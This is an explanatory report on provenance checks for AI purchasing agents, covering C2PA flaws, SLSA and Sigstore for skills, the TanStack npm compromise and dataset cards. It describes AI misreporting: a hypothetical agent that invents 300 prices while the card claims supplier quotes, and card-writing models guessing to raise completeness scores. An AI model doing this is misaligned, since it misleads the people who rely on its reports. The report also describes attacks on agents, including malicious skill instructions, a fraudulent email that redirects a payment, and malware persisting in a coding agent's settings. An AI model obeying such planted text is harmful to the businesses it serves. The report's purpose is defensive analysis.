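In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, most of them from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis that concluded C2PA was not ready for serious use. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products. They also formally modelled the core protocols and used software to look for ways an attacker could interfere.

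They set five security goals. C2PA itself claims only the first two, which are that a validator can detect changes to the manifest and changes to whatever part of the file the hash covers. The researchers added three more that they consider essential:

- The software that makes a manifest and the software that checks it should agree on the timestamp.
- Validators with the same version and trust lists should reach the same verdict.
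- A validator should notice a change to any bit of the file.

They found that C2PA meets none of the five goals. Its failure to meet its own two is more serious than its failure to meet the three added ones, which C2PA never promised.

The main reason for that failure is how C2PA handles revoked certificates. Out of concern for privacy, it made checking for them optional, and the only check it allows is an online query, which can reveal to the issuer what a user is looking at. The researchers argue that a downloadable list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids such lists. A thief with a stolen key can therefore sign a false price list, and a certified validator may accept it even after the owner has revoked the certificate.

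Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues report that months later Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another certified validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither validator's output included the revocation. An agent's verdict on the image would therefore have depended on which validator its developer had chosen. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such contradictions to overly liberal rules, missing information such as version numbers, and a certification process that does not examine source code.

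Timestamps are weak for a different reason. The authority's timestamp covers the signature, but the signed claim doesn't refer to the timestamp. The researchers could therefore replace one timestamp with another, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest authority only certifies the current time, so the obvious use for an attacker is to make old material look new. The purchasing agent might receive last spring's prices with this week's timestamp. To prevent this, the researchers suggest including a timestamped assertion in what the signer signs. The sourcing firm could also put the date in the dataset itself, where the hash would protect it.

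Some parts of a file may be unprotected. A manifest embedded in a file cannot contain a hash of itself, so C2PA lets the hash skip a range of bytes, called an exclusion range. The specification limits this range to the manifest and the file's metadata, which can be important. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's GPS location in the range. The researchers changed the location, and a certified validator displayed the false one. C2PA allows these exclusions so that people can remove private details later. A price dataset with a sidecar doesn't need them, so the manufacturer could reject any dataset manifest that skips part of the file.

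C2PA and its critics also disagree about how long a manifest lasts. According to the specification, validators can keep checking a manifest with a trusted timestamp indefinitely, because the timestamp shows that the certificate was valid at signing. Yet an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates. C2PA's implementation guidance says that software can add a timestamp later if the first signer left it out. This has to happen before the certificate expires, so a company that keeps supplier records for years would need a routine for adding missing timestamps.

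*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes the C2PA conformance programme as verifying that generators, validators and certificate authorities conform to the specification. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relied largely on companies' reports about their own products and set no security requirements for validators. If that is still how it works, a recipient can learn little about a product's security from its certification.

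The researchers say that C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in the same month as their study, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence, and the same caution arguably applies to paying suppliers.

A careful recipient can avoid much of the risk by checking revocation every time, refusing exclusions, ignoring unsigned dates and using one validator that its own staff have tested. These steps don't remove the doubts about elliptic curves, because the specification uses elliptic-curve and RSA signatures, and C2PA's explainer lists post-quantum signatures as future work.

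### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

A manifest can pass every check and still conflict with other evidence. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines files whose manifest and watermark are each valid but contradict each other. For example, an image might carry an AI generator's watermark while its manifest describes it as a photograph.

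The same paper describes two attacks from earlier research. In one, the attacker strips a manifest from a file and attaches a new one with different assertions. This fools a recipient that accepts any signer on its trust list, but not one that requires the sourcing firm's signature. In the other, the attacker crafts content with the same soft binding as a legitimate item, so that a search of the repository returns the legitimate item's manifest. Recipients of datasets can defend against this by using the soft binding only to find a manifest, and accepting the manifest only if its hash matches the data.

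*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends treating a mismatch between a file and its signed history as a reason to investigate. An agent could apply this to prices even without a watermark. If a manifest lists a supplier's quote as an ingredient but the price is double what the supplier charged last month, the agent should ask a person before ordering.

### How far this gets a purchasing agent

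If the price dataset's manifest names the sourcing firm, covers every byte of the file and passes every check, including revocation, the manufacturer can conclude that the firm's key signed this exact file and that the firm declared the history in the manifest. The prices may still be wrong. But if a supplier is later found to have sent false quotes, the manufacturer can search its stored manifests for every dataset that used them, and the firm cannot easily deny what it declared.

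C2PA can be used to sign an agent skill, but it offers few standard ways to describe one. Its AI guidance covers the software that trains and runs models, and recommends signing the list of components that comes with it, but does not mention skills. A publisher could still put a manifest in the front matter of the skill's instructions and use a collection hash for the rest of the folder, which would reveal whether a script had been swapped after signing. C2PA's standard assertions cover things like edits, fonts and depth maps, but not the permissions a skill needs or who has reviewed it. Others may define their own assertions, and a group of registries could agree on a set for skills. Until they do, a recipient's software would be unable to interpret a publisher's custom assertions.

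The guidance does not mention stored memories either, and the format suits them poorly. If the sourcing firm's agent edits its supplier note every week and records each old version as an ingredient, after a year the manifest for a few lines of text could contain about fifty earlier manifests. The format also has no standard assertion for how long a note stays reliable or what a recipient may do based on it.

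Still, a manifest might have helped with the note about the bank account. If the sourcing firm's agent had listed the fraudster's email as an ingredient, the purchasing agent would have seen that the new account number came from a single email with no signed history. C2PA leaves recipients to decide how much to distrust unlabelled material. A rule against changing payment details on the basis of an unsigned email would have stopped the payment.

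## What do SLSA and Sigstore prove about a skill?

C2PA has few standard ways to describe how a publisher made a skill, but software developers have other tools for recording this. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering between the author's files and the finished package. Sigstore is a set of free public services for signing software and logging the signatures. Developers designed both for ordinary programs, which usually need a build step that turns source code into something a computer can run. A skill is mostly text, so SLSA and Sigstore protect it less completely.

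### What an attestation contains

An attestation is a signed statement about an item. SLSA's attestations use the in-toto format, in which each statement has a subject that lists the items by name and hash, a field that identifies the kind of statement, and a predicate that holds the details. A publisher can use the same outer format for a build record, a code review or a scan result. The signature covers the whole statement, so nobody can attach a favourable review to a different file without invalidating the signature.

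For the invoice skill, the subject would be the hash of the packaged folder. The predicate would identify the builder (the system that packaged it), the repository that holds the source files, and the workflow (the automated steps the builder ran). *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces a real example from TanStack, a popular collection of tools for building websites. The builder is a machine hosted by GitHub, the repository is TanStack's own, and the workflow is the one TanStack uses for releases. The package contained malware even though all of these details were accurate.

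### How Sigstore signs without a lasting key

With a traditional signature, the sourcing firm would have to guard a private key for years, and a thief who copied it could sign malicious skills until somebody noticed. Sigstore instead ties each signature to an account or an automated process. As Gupta explains in *Verified Builds*, the resulting claim is that a particular identity signed the item at a particular time.

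Suppose the sourcing firm releases its skill through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running workflows. Signing then takes five steps:

1. The workflow requests an identity token from GitHub. This is a short-lived signed message that identifies the repository and the workflow.
2. The signing software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
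3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The software signs the attestation with the private key, then discards the key.
5. The software submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which records the time.

The manufacturer can check the signature years later, after the certificate has expired, as long as the recorded time falls within the ten minutes the certificate was valid.

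This design avoids much of the trouble that C2PA has with revocation, because a stolen signing key becomes useless almost immediately. An attacker can still steal the identity token, or get malicious code into the workflow and request a token from there. The token from GitHub, the certificate from Fulcio and the log entry would all be genuine.

Short-lived keys also help a little with the current doubts about elliptic curves, which include P-256, the default in Sigstore's signing software. An attacker who could recover a private key from a public one would have to do it within ten minutes, because a later signature would get a later time in the log. The long-lived keys of Sigstore's own services would be better targets, because an attacker with them could issue certificates or backdate log entries.

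The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has a more general design for such logs, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). An issuer signs a statement about an item and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, a signed proof of the entry. If the sourcing firm sent the skill, statement and receipt together, the manufacturer could check them without contacting the log. One log could hold statements about skills, datasets and audits. Like any log entry, a receipt does not show that the statement is true.

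### SLSA's levels

A valid signature on a build record proves little if the developer, or an intruder, could have written anything in it. SLSA's Build track therefore ranks builds by how hard it is to forge the record. The table summarises the levels in SLSA's *Build*. There is also a Level 0, which has no requirements.

| Build level | What it requires | How hard is the record to forge? |
|---|---|---|
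| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Requires a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | A hardened platform that stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing keys away from the build's own steps | Requires exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

Moving from SLSA Level 2 to Level 3 shifts the recipient's trust from every developer to the build platform. SLSA's maintainers explain that at Level 2, anyone who can influence a developer's build steps may be able to compromise the build, so the recipient depends on every developer being careful.

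Someone has to examine the build platform and decide how far to trust it, because an attestation does not include its own SLSA level. The recipient's software then applies that rating to every package the platform signs, so a rating that is too high would make all of those packages look safer than they are.

SLSA's Source track, added in version 1.2, covers the files before the build. It ranks the evidence about how each revision was made. Level 1 requires version control, and Level 2 requires a preserved history and a record of how each revision was made. Level 3 requires the system that hosts the source to continuously enforce the owner's technical rules, and Level 4 requires a second trusted person to review each change. SLSA's maintainers cite SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with repository access added a change that redirected funds to themselves. Review by a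 second person could have caught the change.

Neither track protects against a malicious publisher. According to SLSA's *Source*, the repository's owner alone decides what process a change must go through, and a malicious owner can approve malicious changes. A package's SLSA level also doesn't cover its dependencies.

### What the recipient should check

For the invoice skill, the purchasing agent's software would run these checks in order:

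1. Hash the package and compare the result with the subject of the attestation.
2. Check the signature, the certificate and the log entry.
3. Identify the builder and look up the highest level that the manufacturer accepts for it.
4. Compare the builder, the source repository, the type of build and the build's outside settings with the values the manufacturer expects.
5. Repeat the process for any software the skill depends on.

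Without the fourth check, which is easy to leave out, the others prove very little. A stranger can create a repository, build a malicious skill on GitHub's machines and obtain a valid attestation. The attestation will correctly identify the stranger's repository, so the recipient has to know which repository the skill should come from. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* also recommends rejecting any build setting that the verifying software doesn't recognise, because an attacker could use one to change what the build does.

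The Janssen Project's *SLSA verification*, for example, gives users of its open-source identity software commands that specify the expected repository and release, and another that specifies who should have signed. The manufacturer could take the equivalent values for the skill from its contract with the sourcing firm. It should not take them from the skill's own documentation, because the author of a lookalike skill would list values there that match the lookalike.

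These checks would stop several real kinds of attack. For example, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where Codecov's customers downloaded its software. Comparing the file with the expected build record would have exposed it. However, the procedure assumes that an attacker can start a build and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository or get inside a trusted system. An attacker who does either may pass all five checks.

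### A skill has almost nothing to build

Compiling a program transforms its code, so an intruder can hide malicious changes in the build. The SolarWinds attackers planted software in the company's build system that added malicious behaviour to each build. Packaging the invoice skill, by contrast, may only involve compressing a folder. Build provenance is still useful because it links the package to a repository and a version, which makes an impostor easy to spot. But if the skill's author writes an instruction to send invoices to an outside address, a flawless Level 3 build will package that instruction unchanged.

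For this reason, evidence about source review is more useful for judging a skill than evidence about its build. If the sourcing firm requires two people to approve every change, one dishonest employee can't add the instruction alone. A reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing it, because most of the malicious instructions that VirusTotal found were visible to anyone who read the file. A source attestation can show that a second person approved the change, but not how carefully that person read it. It is weaker evidence when the publisher is unknown, because one person may control both accounts.

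The lack of a build step also makes a skill easier to check. The manufacturer's software can fetch the same version from the sourcing firm's repository and compare the two folders file by file. Two copies of a text file should be identical, whereas compiling the same program twice can produce files that differ in harmless details such as the build time.

A signature would not cover anything the agent fetches after it loads the skill, as with AIR's web-page skill. If the invoice skill's script installed the latest version of a library each time it ran, the signature would not cover that library either. To cover these downloads, the sourcing firm would have to list an exact version and hash for each library and copy any outside instructions into the signed folder. The manufacturer could then run the skill without open internet access, so that any undeclared download would fail.

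A skill also differs from a program in that a language model has to interpret it. A signature fixes the skill's text, but the same signed instructions may lead to different actions when the provider changes its model or when the agent has just read a malicious email. A review of the skill with one model is therefore weaker evidence about how it will behave with another.

### How far has skill signing got?

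NVIDIA is running the most developed public trial, and says it is "publicly experimenting" with signatures on skills for using its own software. It uses Model Signing, a method from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Model Signing signs a list of file hashes, like C2PA's collection hash, so it suits a skill folder as well as a large AI model. A recipient downloads NVIDIA's root certificate and can then check that the files came from NVIDIA and have not changed.

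NVIDIA calls these skills "verified", meaning it has catalogued, scanned, signed and documented them. The documentation is a skill card, a machine-readable file that lists who built the skill, what it depends on and its known risks. Tests of how well the skills work are still to come. NVIDIA does all of this for its own products, so a recipient learns that NVIDIA followed its process but gets no independent opinion of the skill.

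NVIDIA's sample command for checking a signature includes an option to ignore unsigned files, so someone could add a file to the folder after signing and the check would still succeed. The added file might do nothing, but some programs load any file with the right name from their own folder. A cautious recipient should reject files that the signature does not cover.

Red Hat's project is at an earlier stage. It packages skills as images, the format companies already use to distribute software containers, so existing Sigstore tools could sign them. The design has separate commands for signing a skill and for verifying it before installation, but the public plan from 2026 still listed both as unbuilt.

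A common method would probably have to come from the Agent Skills specification, which defines the folder format and has support from more than 70 agent platforms. When Anthropic opened the specification in December 2025, Willison (2025) called it "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified in *Agent Skills*. A publisher could link to an attestation in the specification's free-form field for extra information, but other companies' software would have no rule for where to find the link or how to handle a failed check.

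On 22 October 2026, Anthropic gave the specification to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Jones, in *Agent Skills*, expects a steering committee from several companies to guide the specification. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) proposes versioned releases, a formal process for changes and security guidance for people who write and install skills. It does not mention signing. The specification had no version number at the time, as KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) points out, so a publisher could not state which edition a skill followed. Versioned releases would at least make it possible to add a signing rule that software could refer to.

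### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. All 84 versions had valid attestations. No one had stolen TanStack's npm passwords or forged a signature.

According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attack began the day before, when the attacker copied one of the project's repositories under an unrelated name. The attacker added malicious code to the copy under a made-up identity that imitated Anthropic's Claude. On the morning of 11 May, the attacker submitted the code to TanStack as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can accept or refuse. Before any maintainer had approved it, TanStack's automation ran the code to measure its effect on package size.

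The code left altered files in a cache, which stores files so that later workflows don't have to download them again. The attacker then edited the pull request so that it appeared to change nothing and closed it, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

About eight hours later, a maintainer accepted two unrelated, legitimate changes. Each started TanStack's release workflow, which loaded the altered files from the cache. The malware obtained the workflow's identity token and used it to publish directly to npm. It published one version of each package at about 19:20 UTC and another about six minutes later.

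The malware ran when someone installed an infected package. It collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, then tried to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. SLSA's maintainers count more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Kurmi, of the security firm StepSecurity, found that the malware also added itself to the settings of Claude Code, a coding agent, so that it would survive a restart. The attack also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage did not extend beyond its GitHub environment to customers' production systems.

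Outside researchers reported the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack had no alerts of its own and says it was lucky. The malware had broken the project's tests, which made the releases easy to notice, and a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removing the packages also took time. npm does not let a maintainer withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to deprecate the versions and ask npm to take them down.

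A recipient that followed the checks above would have accepted these packages. The hashes matched, the signatures were valid, and the builder, repository, workflow and branch were as expected.

### Would Level 3 have stopped it?

SLSA's maintainers say that npm's provenance only reaches Build Level 2, although Kurmi reported on the day of the attack that the packages had valid Level 3 attestations, and several other reports said the same. If those reports were right, SLSA's highest build level would have failed completely. The build ran on a hosted platform that signed the record, but Level 3 also requires that one build cannot poison another's cache, reach the platform's signing secrets or affect a later build, and the attack broke all three rules.

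They are right about the level, because the isolation rules are in the specification itself and TanStack's build plainly did not meet them. The attestation that Kurmi reproduces lists an ordinary GitHub machine as the builder and includes no level. Some GitHub builds can reach Level 3, but only if developers run the build in a shared workflow instead of writing their own, which may explain some of the confusion.

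SLSA's maintainers also claim that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route, and TanStack's own analysis supports them. TanStack found that the attack required three weaknesses, including the shared cache. Proper isolation would have kept the altered files out of the release workflow.

The defence does not, however, cover TanStack's decision to run a stranger's code with the project's privileges, which SLSA's maintainers concede is outside the specification. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces an earlier attack on Nx, another development tool, to the same kind of workflow, which the attacker used to steal an npm publishing token. A Level 3 builder cannot stop someone from publishing with a stolen token, so it can help only recipients that refuse packages without the expected build record.

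An isolated builder will also package whatever its declared inputs contain. If the invoice skill's script includes a compromised library, a Level 3 attestation will accurately record a compromised package. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* similarly warns about release workflows that load other people's automation without pinning its version. On GitHub, reaching Level 3 means trusting whoever controls the shared workflow, which leaves attackers with fewer targets but makes that workflow a more valuable one.

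According to SLSA's description, Level 2 provenance may be easy to forge, yet professional security researchers mistook a Level 2 record for Level 3. A developer configuring a purchasing agent could easily make the same mistake. The agent's policy should therefore list the builders it accepts and the confirmed level of each, and treat the mere presence of SLSA provenance as weak evidence.

### What would have caught the packages?

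SLSA's maintainers recommend several controls in addition to Level 3. The controls address different attacks, and some would not have helped TanStack's users.

A recipient can set a policy on which builders, repositories and settings it accepts. Such a policy stops impostors, but the malicious TanStack packages came from the expected builder and would have passed. A recipient can also require source attestations, which show whether the right people reviewed each change. The TanStack packages would probably have passed this check too, because the changes on the main branch were legitimate and the malware came in through the cache. Source attestations would be much more useful for the invoice skill, where the most likely danger is a harmful line of text.

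Checking every attestation for a skill and all its libraries is a lot of work. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary, in which a trusted verifier checks the evidence and signs a statement of the result. The manufacturer could hire a security company to do this, and the purchasing agent would check one signature instead of dozens. The summary is only as reliable as the verifier's checks. A verifier that had relied on TanStack's build attestations would have signed a favourable summary of malware.

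An independent rebuilder, which fetches the source and builds the package again on its own machines, would have done better. Those machines would not have had the altered cache, so the rebuilt package would have lacked the malware, and comparing it with the npm version would have revealed the difference. Even comparing the new version with the old one would have given a recipient good reason to stop. In the package that Kurmi compared with a clean predecessor, the compromised version had 23 extra files and unpacked to 3.7 times the size.

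Monitoring might also have caught the attack. Both release workflows failed, yet new packages appeared while they were running. SLSA's maintainers point out that an alert for this combination would have revealed the attack within minutes, although ordinary verification tools do not check for it. The workflows failed only because the malware broke the tests, so the alert would not have caught malware that let the tests pass.

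GitHub, which owns npm, has since closed parts of the attack route. GitHub reports that since June 2026 less trusted workflows can no longer alter the cache they share with others, and that its standard tool for fetching code refuses untrusted proposals in the riskiest situations unless a developer overrides it. Maintainers can also choose to have npm hold each new version until a person approves it with a second login factor. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes developers discussing a weakness that this approval step addresses, which is that a compromised workflow can obtain permission to publish every package tied to its repository. TanStack has removed the risky trigger and switched off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

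The easiest way for a recipient to protect itself may be to wait before installing a new version. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default, except for security fixes. Researchers spotted the malicious TanStack packages in about 20 minutes, so a purchasing agent with a three-day rule would almost certainly have avoided them. The rule only helps if someone else examines the new version in the meantime, which is much more likely for a famous library than for one firm's invoice skill.

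## What does a dataset card tell a recipient?

SLSA and Sigstore can show which workflow packaged a file, but the purchasing agent also needs to know what the numbers in the price dataset mean. A column headed "price" might contain list prices or negotiated ones, for a single bolt or a box of a thousand, and the sourcing firm might have collected them last week or last spring. Publishers put this information in a dataset card, a document that describes what a dataset contains, where it came from and what it is suitable for.

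### From datasheets to Hugging Face

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their properties and operating limits. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues proposed similar datasheets for data, with questions about who collected it, how and why. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) describes several related proposals, including data statements in 2018 and data cards in 2022. Another, the Data Nutrition Label, is modeled on American food labels and has 55 questions for publishers, who answer most of them in free text that people could read but software could do little with.

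Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, also hosts datasets and has its own card format. The card is the README file in the dataset's folder, with short fields at the top for software and prose below for people. AI Alliance's *Dataset Specification*, written for an open catalogue of datasets, describes each field, including those for the licence, the source datasets, and whether people or machines produced the text and labels. The prose covers how the publisher collected and processed the data, any personal information in it, and its known biases and limitations.

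The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, adds its own fields to make lineage clearer. It asks for a unique identifier, an issue date, the dates over which the data was produced and the location of any consent documents. It also requires a new card for every derived dataset. None of these fields holds a hash or a signature. The identifier is only a label, so it stays the same if somebody changes a price in the data.

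### Cards that software can read

Croissant is the most widely used machine-readable format. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, develops it on top of schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to describe their contents to search engines. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), a Croissant file has four parts: general information about the dataset, a list of its files, the structure of its records, and details for machine learning, such as which records are for training and which are for testing. A program can use the file to load a dataset that is new to it.

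Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) also recommends W3C's PROV vocabulary for lineage. A publisher can attach a PROV record to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, so the sourcing firm could link every price to the quote it came from. A separate set of responsible-AI fields covers matters such as collection methods, biases and limitations. The first version of that set has no term for synthetic data, according to MIT's documentation for the Croissant Baker tool. The tool adds its own term, which other software may not recognise.

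A Croissant file can include a SHA-256 hash for each data file. MLCommons strongly recommends this for versioned datasets but does not require it. Several of the specification's examples give a "sha256" value of 32 hexadecimal digits, half the length of a real SHA-256 hash, so a recipient that checked those values strictly would reject the files. The fields for datasets and files do not include a signature.

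The Data Provenance Standards come from 19 large corporations, including IBM, Walmart and Pfizer, and cover data that companies buy, sell and share. OASIS, a standards body, is now turning them into a formal standard. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) announced a first draft dated 7 May, with comments open until 12 June. In the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, committee co-chair Lisa Bobbitt of Cisco lists the baseline fields. Her list covers rights, dates and storage locations well, but has no hash or signature.

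A bill of materials lists the components of a software product, and versions for AI can list datasets among them. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. *TAIBOM* (2025) criticises both for recording too little about a dataset's structure and its role in training, and proposes a rival format whose dataset records are hashed and signed by default. It describes SPDX as having no special schema for data, which seems out of date because SPDX 3.0 introduced a dataset profile in 2024.

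| Format | Source and collection | Licence and use | Processing and synthetic content | Hash or signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face card | Source datasets; prose on collection | Licence; intended uses | Prose on processing; a "machine-generated" label | Neither |
| Croissant 1.1 | PROV records; collection fields | Licence; machine-readable conditions | PROV records; no standard label for synthetic data | Optional hash for each file |
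| Data Provenance Standards | Source, lineage and dates | Legal rights, intended use and restrictions | How the data was generated | Neither in Bobbitt's list |
| SPDX 3.0 | Collection process | Licence; intended use | Preprocessing | Optional hash |
| CycloneDX | Links to outside sources | Licence | Free description | Optional hash and signature |

### How complete are the cards?

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the licences of text datasets, found that hosting sites often omitted licences or listed them incorrectly. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Liang and Zou studied dataset cards across Hugging Face and found that popular datasets had much fuller cards than datasets with no downloads.

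*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 3,338 datasets and the models and apps connected with them. It found that 34.7% of the datasets had no README, which on Hugging Face means no card, and 96.5% had no licence file. Many of those without a licence file may still name a licence in a metadata field, but some licences also require publishers to pass on the full terms and copyright notice.

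Records of which models used a dataset are even rarer. Of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, only 7.1% named any training dataset in their metadata. If someone discovered that a popular dataset was poisoned, most of the models trained on it would be hard to find. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports dataset information in 39.35% of roughly 98,000 bills of materials generated for Hugging Face models. It covered far fewer models, so the higher figure is not evidence that documentation has improved.

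The Open Data Institute counts over 800,000 Hugging Face datasets with Croissant metadata, but this figure overstates how well the datasets are documented. Platforms such as Hugging Face generate the metadata from the data files. This only works for structural fields such as column names (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026, *CroissantMiner*), so somebody still has to write down how the data was collected.

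Arda and colleagues checked 602 papers that describe datasets, mostly popular ones from Hugging Face, for the information needed to fill in 30 Croissant fields. On average, the papers documented 19.2 of them. Nearly all papers named the creators, and over 90% discussed limitations and suitable uses, but fewer than a quarter gave the period in which the data was collected. For a price dataset, that would be one of the most important fields. These figures are approximate because AI models extracted the information and people checked the results for only 102 of the papers. Less popular datasets are probably documented less well.

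NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI research conference, now requires responsible-AI fields in the Croissant file of every dataset submitted to its evaluations and datasets track. This rule should make cards more complete, but a program that checks whether a field is filled in cannot verify that the answer is true.

### How accurate are they?

Accuracy is harder to measure than completeness, because the auditor needs something to compare the card with. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) used official statistics to audit Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a synthetic dataset of fictional Koreans, and found that a dataset can match the statistics for each characteristic separately and still get the combinations wrong.

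The same thing could happen with prices. Suppose a card correctly reports that half the offers are cheap and that half promise fast delivery. The offers the purchasing agent wants, those that are both cheap and fast, could then be anywhere from none to half of the total. If a model had filled in the two columns independently, about a quarter of the offers would be both, regardless of what the suppliers actually offer. The audit recommends that cards state which combinations the publisher has checked, in a form that software can read. It also recommends disclosing simplified categories, such as the Korean dataset's reduction of six kinds of military service status to two.

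### Are cards written by AI models any better?

People create more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face, far more than anyone could document by hand. Arda and colleagues tested how well an AI model could write the cards instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the 30 fields for 102 papers, and 22 volunteers compared its answers with the papers. They rated 83.4% of the answers fully correct. Most of the errors were incomplete answers or information in the wrong field. Invented content made up 9.7% of the errors, or about 1.6% of all ratings.

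The volunteers saw the model's answer before judging it, which may have made them more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the ranked systems, scored 0.71 out of 1 in a stricter comparison against the corrected answers. Newer models may do better. Dividing the work into several steps or among several agents lowered the scores. A system that read the whole paper once missed 2.4% of the documented responsible-AI fields, while the more elaborate systems missed between 10.9% and 14.8%. The most cautious system, which discarded long answers when it could not find a supporting quotation in the paper, missed the most.

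AI models can therefore make cards more complete only when the missing information is recorded somewhere, and a poorly designed measure of completeness could encourage them to guess the rest. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), a paper on generating cards with AI, scores a missing field as 0 and a filled field between 0.25 and 1, depending on confidence. Suppose a card has 30 fields and the model is certain of 19. Leaving the other 11 blank gives a score of 19/30, or 0.63. Filling them with low-confidence guesses, at 0.25 each, raises the score to 0.73, although a recipient would be better off with the blanks.

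The Croissant Baker tool avoids this by deriving the structural fields from the files and including responsible-AI fields only if the user supplies them. Similarly, the sourcing firm's software could count the rows and log which quotes the agent opened, and an employee could write the parts that require knowing how the firm works.

### What the purchasing agent can recompute

Suppose the sourcing firm's price dataset has 4,000 rows and comes with a card. The purchasing agent's software can check some of the card's entries using only the dataset file.

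| Entry on the card | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|
| The file's SHA-256 hash | Yes, by hashing the file |
| 4,000 rows and six columns | Yes, by counting |
| Every price is a positive number | Yes, by reading the column |
| No duplicate rows | Yes, by comparing the rows |
| Prices are in euros and exclude delivery | Only by comparing them with quotes or invoices |
| Collected between 1 and 5 December | Only from outside records; dates in the file could be false too |
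| Every price comes from a supplier's written quote | Only by obtaining the quotes or asking the suppliers |
| No model generated any of the prices | Not from the file |
| Clients may use the data but not resell it | The firm can set this condition, but the recipient cannot tell whether the suppliers agreed to it |

Suppose the firm's agent found quotes for only 3,700 of the parts and had a language model estimate the other 300 prices, but the card still attributes every price to a written quote. Checks of the hash, row count, columns and duplicates would all pass, because none of them depends on where a price came from.

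Asking suppliers about a random sample of prices would reveal much more. Since 7.5% of the prices are invented, a sample of 30 has about a 10% chance (0.925^30) of containing only genuine prices, and so about a 90% chance of including at least one invented price. An invented price could still go unnoticed if the estimate happened to match what the supplier charges. Checking 30 prices takes some effort, but far less than checking all 4,000.

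### Signing the card and the data together

If the card is unsigned, an intruder in the registry could replace the prices and update the card's hash to match. The intruder could also leave the data alone and change "estimated by a model" to "supplier quote", or take the card from a carefully collected dataset and attach it to a worthless one.

The sourcing firm can prevent all of this by putting the data's hash on the card and then signing the card, much as a C2PA manifest binds statements to data. It could also sign a Croissant file with Sigstore, as long as the Croissant file includes a hash for every data file.

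MLCommons advises publishers not to give a hash for a file they expect to update, because the old hash would cause errors once the file changed. If the sourcing firm kept a single price list at a fixed address and updated it every hour, a card that followed this advice would contain no hash for checking the prices. The specification's example of stock prices suggests writing each day's data to a new file and never changing that file. The firm could then sign a card for each day, and the manufacturer could later show exactly which prices its agent had used.

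If the firm signs the card that hides the 300 estimates, every cryptographic check will still succeed. The firm could also sign two cards for the same file, telling one client that the prices are quotes and another that some are estimates. Each card would verify. Clients could discover the contradiction by comparing cards, or by searching a transparency log if the firm had to record every card there.

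### Meaning and limits of use

The best argument for cards is that they contain information no hash or signature can provide. Many mistakes with data involve no dishonesty, and a good card can prevent some of them. For example, an agent can place a bad order from an authentic price list if it reads a price per thousand as a price per item. Croissant lets a publisher describe each column and link it to a standard definition, so different companies' software can interpret it the same way. The publisher can also use the card to warn that prices are good enough for comparing suppliers but too old for placing orders.

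MLCommons (2026) presents Croissant 1.1 as a way for agents to check automatically whether a proposed use is permitted. A publisher can express conditions in two existing vocabularies, DUO for simple consent terms and ODRL for detailed permissions. But Chernov (2026) objects in *A Policy Profile for Croissant* that the specification never explains how software should reach a decision, so two programs could follow the standard and disagree about the same request. The standard also doesn't specify what a program should do when it doesn't understand a condition, so one might refuse the data while another ignores the condition and uses the data anyway.

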